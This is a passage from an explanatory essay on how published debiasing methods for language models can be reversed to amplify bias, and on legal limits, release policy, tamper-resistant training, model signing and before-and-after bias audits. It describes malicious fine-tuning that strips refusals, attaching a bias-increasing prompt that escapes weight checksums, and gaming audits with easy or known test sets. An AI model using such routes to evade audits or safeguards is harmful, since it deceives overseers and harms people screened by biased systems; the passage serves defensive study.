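Withholding makes more sense for deliberately biased models, because someone who couldn't train one might still be able to use one. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) describes a suitable compromise. The researchers made a series of increasingly harmful models to test a method for auditing bias, then released the auditing code and test sentences but withheld the models, much as Islam and colleagues did with theirs. This prevents other researchers from checking the results on the same models.

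### What the law covers

Discrimination law applies to how people use a model. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from rejecting applicants because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Two European Union directives from 2000 contain similar rules on racial or ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and a 2006 directive covers sex. An employer who deliberately used a biased model to reject women would break these rules whether the bias came from a reversed debiasing method, a hostile prompt or a prejudiced manager.

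This is the only measure in use that clearly applies to someone who changes the sign in public code and then uses the result to harm people. However, such misuse is hard to prove, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision rather than the pattern across thousands, and has no access to the code.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended it in July 2026. The new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data, such as a person's ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and only as far as "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection authorities had asked for that standard in January, according to the National Law Review.

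The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists the main conditions for using personal data to correct bias. A provider may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would be insufficient. It must also limit reuse, keep the data secure and delete it after correcting the bias. The amendment extends this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them.

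Suppose a bank collected customers' ethnicity to make its credit model fairer, and an employee then used the same records to widen the gap between groups. The bank could not rely on Article 4a, which permits using such data only to detect and correct bias. But ADEPT can be reversed with ordinary news sentences and word lists, without customer data, so the article would not normally apply.

The Act's general duties for high-risk systems would matter more because they include examining training data for bias. They do not yet apply to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring. The amendment postponed the start date for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

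Before its amendment, the AI Act did not apply to research, testing or development done before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the wording quoted in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the amended text, still lists exceptions for research. Scientists can therefore study reversed debiasing in a laboratory, and the Act becomes relevant when someone puts the result to use.

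Kaffee and colleagues make a similar argument, taken from earlier writing on forbidden science, that governments should forbid the misuse and leave the research legal. They reason that bans on a line of research are hard to enforce across borders, laws fall behind the technology, and nobody can reliably predict which findings will be harmful.

### Should debiasing code be public?

None of these measures can stop someone from reversing a published method, but keeping the method secret would protect very little. The reversal is obvious to anyone who understands the formula, and the idea is not new. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng et al., 2020), published two years before ADEPT, describes a single approach that can either make generated text favour one group over another or even out the treatment of both.

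Secrecy would also make it harder to find out whether debiasing works. BiasEdit's code is public, so other researchers could run it, and they found that it damaged language ability more than Xu and colleagues had described. Raj and colleagues also compared BiasEdit with their own method, and on a 27-billion-parameter model, BiasEdit reached low bias only with much weaker reasoning.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* found that debiasing can also increase some biases by accident. A company that relied on a secret method might never learn that this had happened, so secrecy could let such increases continue while doing little to prevent deliberate ones.

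Restrictions would hurt small developers most, because they can't afford to develop their own methods. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, researchers debiased the base version of Llama 3 8B, then loaded the resulting weight changes into the version trained to follow instructions. That version's overall StereoSet stereotype score fell from 66.0 to 50.8, close to the ideal of 50, while its language modelling score fell only from 91.1 to 89.8. A small developer could therefore download shared weight changes instead of doing the debiasing training themselves.

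The same result is a reason for some caution. If weight changes that increase bias transfer equally well, which that study did not test, one published file of them could make a whole family of models more prejudiced. Someone might also be able to produce that file by reversing a published debiasing file. This would take less skill than training a model, so the argument that reversal is obvious from the formula applies less well to finished files.

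The case for publishing methods and auditing code is strong, because they help honest users a great deal and add little to what a misuser can already do. But when researchers have deliberately made a model prejudiced, they have good reason to share it only on request, because it is ready to run and few people outside research have a legitimate use for it.

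## Can a model be made hard to bias, or the change be detected?

Licences and release rules don't make a downloaded model harder to change. Developers could instead train a model before release so that harmful changes are difficult or ruin it. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this for models whose weights may become public through an open release or a leak. They aim to make adapting the model to a harmful task so difficult that an attacker would do just as well with an untrained model, but they don't claim this would stop every attacker.

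### A poor starting point for a harmful task

A pre-trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, which helps honest and malicious users alike. Henderson and colleagues measure this advantage by comparing the model with one whose weights are random:

$$E_n(\theta)=\max_{f}M\left(f(\theta,D_n)\right)-\max_{f}M\left(f(\theta^{r},D_n)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the pre-trained weights, $\theta^{r}$ for the random ones, $D_n$ for $n$ training examples and $M$ for performance after fine-tuning. The maximum represents an attacker who tries many fine-tuning procedures $f$ and keeps the best. An ideal self-destructing model has an $E_n$ of zero or less on the harmful task but still performs well on useful ones.

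The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates the attack in every round. The program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps and records the copy's loss $\ell^{h}_k$ after each step. It then adjusts the original model to minimise

$$\ell^{d}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^{h}_k$$

where $\ell^{d}$ is the loss on a useful task. The model therefore learns to be good at the useful task and to stay bad at the harmful one even after fine-tuning. The second term is a loss with its sign reversed, like the ones that can ruin models in unlearning, so the first term is needed to keep the network from forgetting everything.

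A reversed loss causes another problem when the harmful task has only two answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but an attacker could swap its answers and be right every time. To prevent this, MLAC finds the best simple correction to the copy's answers before it calculates the loss. This modestly improved the protection on average.

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, using professional biographies. The harmful task was identifying a person's gender, and the useful task was identifying their profession. In the original biographies, even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90 percent accuracy from ten examples. Pre-training therefore gave an attacker little advantage for MLAC to remove, so the researchers replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make pre-training matter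 more.

After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, the researchers simulated an attacker who tried 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings, and repeated the search six times with different data and random seeds. The attacker could choose settings using the data used for the final score, which made the test harder for MLAC. The protected model was still almost no better at identifying gender than one with random weights, regardless of the number of examples. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning in MLAC was enough, although the attacker could use up to 1,000. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without simulating later fine-tuning, had no apparent effect on the attacker's results.

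The protected model also needed fewer examples than the original BERT-tiny to learn to classify professions. But MLAC had already trained it on that task, so the experiment shows only that one chosen ability can survive. It doesn't show that the model stays useful for other tasks.

### Why blocking gender identification is different

Identifying someone's gender from a text that does not state it is different from amplifying a stereotype, which changes how a model uses gender information that the text may state openly. A model that cannot guess a nurse's gender from a biography without pronouns could still associate the word "nurse" with "woman". MLAC might help if an employer removed names and pronouns from applications, because a biased model would then have to infer gender before it could discriminate, and a protected model would be worse at inferring it.

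An attacker who only wants to identify gender can train a small model from scratch, given enough data, but one who wants a biased system for ranking job applicants usually also needs the general language ability of a pre-trained model.

MLAC could in principle simulate a reversed ADEPT and penalise the resulting bias, but Henderson and colleagues did not try anything like this. They also left attacks that use prefix tuning, which is closely related to ADEPT's prompt tuning, for future work. A defence against changes to the weights might not work against an artificial prompt added before the input.

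### Newer defences for open-weight models

Researchers have since applied the idea to much larger models, mostly to stop people from removing a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) deliberately create the collapse that Yang and colleagues expected reversal to cause by itself. Their method, SEAM, trains a model so that the gradients of harmful and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions. Each step of harmful fine-tuning then tends to reduce the model's general ability. SEAM also makes the harmful task slower to learn, so an attacker needs more of these damaging steps.

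Before any attack, SEAM lowered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6 percent to 50.8. The strongest of five attacks lowered it to below 30 percent, close to guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10 percent while its general score stays above 30, and no attack in their main comparison met both conditions. In a separate test with kinds of harmful text that SEAM's training had not included, one attack narrowly met them, with a harmfulness score of 11.7 and a general score of 49.7.

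PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), is designed to keep the model safe after an attack instead of making it collapse. It simulates many steps of harmful fine-tuning and records the resulting change in the weights, called a task vector. It then trains the model to give safe answers even with that vector added. It reuses each vector for several training steps to save computing time.

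In one test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful fine-tuning succeeded on 18 percent of test prompts with the PATCHER defence and on 56 percent with ordinary safety training. Three earlier defences all did worse than ordinary safety training, by margins ranging from slight to large. When the attacker used a different set of examples, the success rate was 71 percent with PATCHER and 76 percent with ordinary safety training, so PATCHER's benefit depends heavily on the attack.

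Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to slow harmful training. Earlier work did this by raising the condition number, the ratio between the loss's strongest and weakest curvature. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a high condition number only weakens the guarantee of fast training, which can still happen if the gradients are large. Their method, BECON, therefore also makes the harmful loss nearly flat around the released model. They report that it resists harmful fine-tuning and largely preserves general ability. Their proofs assume plain gradient descent and a bowl-shaped loss, but real language models have far more complicated losses.

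*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a different kind of sabotage. The model behaves normally until someone edits its weights to remove its refusals. It then gives fluent answers in which some critical details are wrong, and the attacker cannot tell which answers to trust. Seven of the eight models tested met preregistered criteria for effectiveness. This could deter someone who needs accurate instructions, but a model can discriminate even when its facts are wrong.

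*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best protection against harmful fine-tuning has generally lasted only several hundred training steps when outside teams tested it.

### Could these defences stop a reversed debiasing method?

The defences above were built for harmful requests and were tested mostly on the answers to such requests. Those tests do not measure whether a polite model ranks men and women differently. Applying the defences to reversal also raises a new difficulty, because increasing and reducing bias involve the same quantity with opposite signs.

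If a developer used BECON's approach to flatten ADEPT's bias term around the released model, it would slow further debiasing as much as reversing it, because the gradients of $L_{bias}$ and $-L_{bias}$ have the same size. An honest user who found a remaining stereotype would have trouble removing it. The protection might also be weak, since Adam compensates for small gradients.

SEAM's approach does distinguish between the two directions. Let $g$ be the gradient of the bias term and $b$ the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. Reversal follows the gradient $-g$, and

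$$\cos(-g,b)=-\cos(g,b)$$

If training made $g$ point towards $b$, a small step that increased bias would damage the model, while a small step that reduced bias would improve it. This is only a prediction from the formulas, and it might fail for larger steps.

Developers could also remove stereotyped text before training. Casper and colleagues conclude from recent studies that filtering out a whole scientific field can produce lasting safeguards, but filtering for simpler tendencies such as toxicity does not. Stereotypes are probably more like toxicity than like a scientific field, because they appear throughout ordinary text and a model can relearn them from a few examples.

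Developers rarely report using such defences. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025 and found no mention of training to resist tampering. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on how the model behaved after deliberate harmful fine-tuning.

### Checking the files

If prevention fails, someone may still be able to detect the change. The simplest way is to compare checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one number in a model's weights produces a different code. A user who downloads a model from an unofficial site can compare its checksum with the one the developer published.

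A digital signature also shows who published the list of checksums. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for these signatures. The developer lists every file in the release with its checksum, then signs the list with a private key. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a free program that signs and checks models this way.

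The list should cover every file because a reversed debiasing method doesn't have to change the main weights. Someone could leave BERT untouched and attach an ADEPT prompt trained to increase bias. The checksum of BERT's weights would still match, and the difference would show up only if the prompt file were checked too. Applying a steering vector while the model runs might not change any model file.

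Signatures are a well-established defence against tampering, but they don't show whether a model is biased. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), acknowledges that signing does not guarantee fairness. If an employee flips the sign of the debiasing objective before training, the company's signature on the biased model will still be valid. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes a model's checksum and requires a new signature, so a mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing.

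CoSAI also recommends signing other claims, such as which process and inputs produced the model or how it scored on a benchmark. A signed record of the training code would be more useful against reversal than a signature on the weights alone, because a reviewer could compare the code with the published method and find the extra minus sign. The reviewer would still have to trust whoever signed the record. CoSAI also advises signing as soon as possible after training, since an insider could alter the model before publication.

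An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract the original from the modified version to see which layers changed. If the developer has published a debiasing update $\tau$, the auditor could also compare its direction with the observed change $\Delta$:

$$\cos(\Delta,\tau)=\frac{\Delta\cdot\tau}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert\tau\rVert}$$

A value near −1 would suggest that someone had applied the update in reverse, at any strength. This test is only a suggestion, and it could miss a biased model that someone trained separately, because that training might change the weights very differently.

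Sometimes nobody knows which original to use. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can determine whether two models were trained independently, which could help identify the parent of an unlabelled model. These tests work less well on models made by merging several others, or when someone has deliberately hidden a model's origin. Watermarks, which developers embed in a model to identify it later, can disappear after ordinary fine-tuning or compression.

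### Scores that keep their sign

Checking whether a change to a model increased bias requires running the same bias tests before and after it. The score must show the direction of the bias, because the same change can strengthen some stereotypes and reverse others, as ADEPT did with BERT-large. StereoSet's icat score doesn't show direction. If two models have equal language modelling scores, one that prefers the stereotype 70 percent of the time gets the same icat score as one that prefers it 30 percent of the time.

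A signed bias score can still hide bias if it averages opposite errors, which cancel out. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* examined this with questions that give a model a factual premise and a generalisation about a group. The model must decide whether the premise supports the generalisation, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer is always "neither". An established bias score for these questions subtracts the errors that go against a stereotype from those that agree with it.

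On an older set of questions, RoBERTa made stereotyped errors on 1.31 percent and anti-stereotyped errors on 1.27 percent. The combined score, which is the first rate minus the second, was 0.04. On a harder set, the rates were 16.78 and 15.95 percent, for a combined score of 0.83. Both error rates were more than twelve times as high on the harder set, but the combined score remained close to zero.

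Some of these errors have nothing to do with bias. A model may wrongly label a premise about wealth inequality as contradicting the claim that white people live in clean households, and make the same mistake when the claim is about Black people. The paper compares paired questions and counts an error as bias only if the model's answer depends on the group. ELECTRA, another model, got 76 percent of the religion questions wrong, but it always made the same error for both groups. Paired questions would be especially useful for auditing reversal, because reversal might damage a model as well as bias it.

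### Benchmarks that are too easy

The researchers made the harder questions by changing words in the older ones. A language model suggested the replacements, and the researchers kept the new questions that at least one of three test models got wrong. They then checked the questions by hand and added a matching version about the other group. This produced 12,860 questions, compared with about 2,300 in the older set.

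Average accuracy across four models fell from about 95 percent to 57.5 percent. Selection explains part of this fall, because the researchers discarded new questions that three of the models all answered correctly. The fourth model, ALBERT, is better evidence because it played no part in the selection, and its accuracy still fell from over 90 percent to 68.9 percent.

A biased model could therefore pass an audit because the questions were too easy, whether by accident or, as the paper warns, on purpose. According to the paper, when a benchmark detects no bias, this is probably because the benchmark is too limited, not because the model is unbiased.

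Overall averages can mislead in the same way. Merlinite, a text-generating model, gave biased answers to 7.4 percent of the harder questions, but to 28.7 percent of those about Black people and drugs. The latter rate fell to 8.9 percent when the researchers reworded the instructions. An audit should therefore report each stereotype separately and test several wordings of the instructions.

### Side effects on other groups

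Auditors also need to test groups that the change was not supposed to affect. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* is the most direct evidence for this. The study covers four debiasing methods and ten models with one to seven billion parameters. Two of the methods remove a bias direction from the model's activations, at one layer or at five. The other two are BiasEdit and a written instruction to avoid stereotypes.

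Each method targeted gender, profession, race and religion in turn, for a total of 160 experiments. The researchers measured all four kinds of bias in each experiment, which gave 160 results for the targeted bias and 480 for the others. The icat score improved significantly in only 20.6 percent of the results for the targeted bias, and became significantly worse in 31.5 percent of the results for the others. When the researchers targeted race, for example, the average icat score fell by 1.70 points for race and by 3.20 for profession.

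A lower icat score does not always mean more bias, because it can also reflect a loss of language ability. The stereotype score alone can also mislead in this study, because the researchers counted any fall as a success, even if it took the score below the ideal of 50. By that count, BiasEdit succeeded on the targeted bias in 72.5 percent of experiments, compared with 35 to 45 percent for the other methods. One of the three largest reductions in the stereotype score for an untargeted bias also came with a drop of more than 20 percent in the language modelling score.

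Small samples made some side effects hard to measure. The test had 976 questions about race but only 78 about religion. If the questions are independent and the true score is 50, the measured score would usually fall within about 3 points of 50 for race and about 11 points for religion. This random variation may partly explain why religion showed both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations.

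The goal of all 160 experiments was to reduce bias. They show that a targeted change can spread to other groups, but not whether reversing the method would leave those groups better or worse off.

### A before-and-after audit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a model that ranks job applications, and a contractor returns a modified version described as debiased. The company first uses a checksum to confirm that its own copy is the original. It then writes 2,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a man or a woman, half for engineering jobs and half for nursing jobs. The words and tasks in these pairs match the model's real use because standard word lists can miss changes that affect that use. The company also writes 100 pairs that differ only in the applicant's religion, A or B.

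For each pair, the company records which applicant the model ranks higher. The gap is the percentage of pairs in which the man wins minus the percentage in which the woman wins, so a positive number favours men. For religion, a positive number favours group A. To see whether a change could be due to chance, the company counts the pairs in which the winner changed:

$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs that switched towards men (or group A) and $c$ the number that switched towards women (or group B). If the modification had no consistent effect, $z$ would usually lie between −2 and 2.

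| Test | Pairs | Gap before | Gap after | $b$ | $c$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering jobs | 1,000 | +8 | +24 | 110 | 30 | 6.8 |
| Nursing jobs | 1,000 | −10 | −26 | 25 | 105 | −7.0 |
| Both jobs combined | 2,000 | −1 | −1 | 135 | 135 | 0 |
| Religion | 100 | +2 | +8 | 9 | 6 | 0.8 |

The modified model favours men much more for engineering and women much more for nursing, so the company should reject it, even though the combined result does not show this change. The religion result is inconclusive. If 2,000 pairs produced the same proportions, $z$ would be about 3.5, so the company needs more pairs before it can rule out a side effect.

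The company also checks how often the model ranks qualified applicants above unqualified ones. The rate is 91 percent before the change and 90 percent after, so a test of usefulness alone would have missed the problem. The company can't tell from these results whether the contractor acted deliberately, because a reversed sign, a careless choice of training data or an intentional attack could each produce them. The next step would be to inspect the code.

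The contractor could also prepare for a test that is public or never changes, so the company should keep some applications secret and write new ones for each audit. It should test the complete system, including any attached prompt or steering vector, and repeat the audit after every change. These precautions are sensible but untested. The studies above support scoring each stereotype separately, using words that match the application and testing untargeted groups, but none of them measured how reliably such an audit would catch a reversed debiasing method.

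If the company itself wanted a biased model, outsiders such as a rejected applicant or a regulator might have no access to the weights, so they could not run audits based on steering. They could still send matched applications to the finished system, and enough pairs could expose unequal treatment. But without the original model, they could not tell whether someone had increased the model's bias or it had always been that biased.
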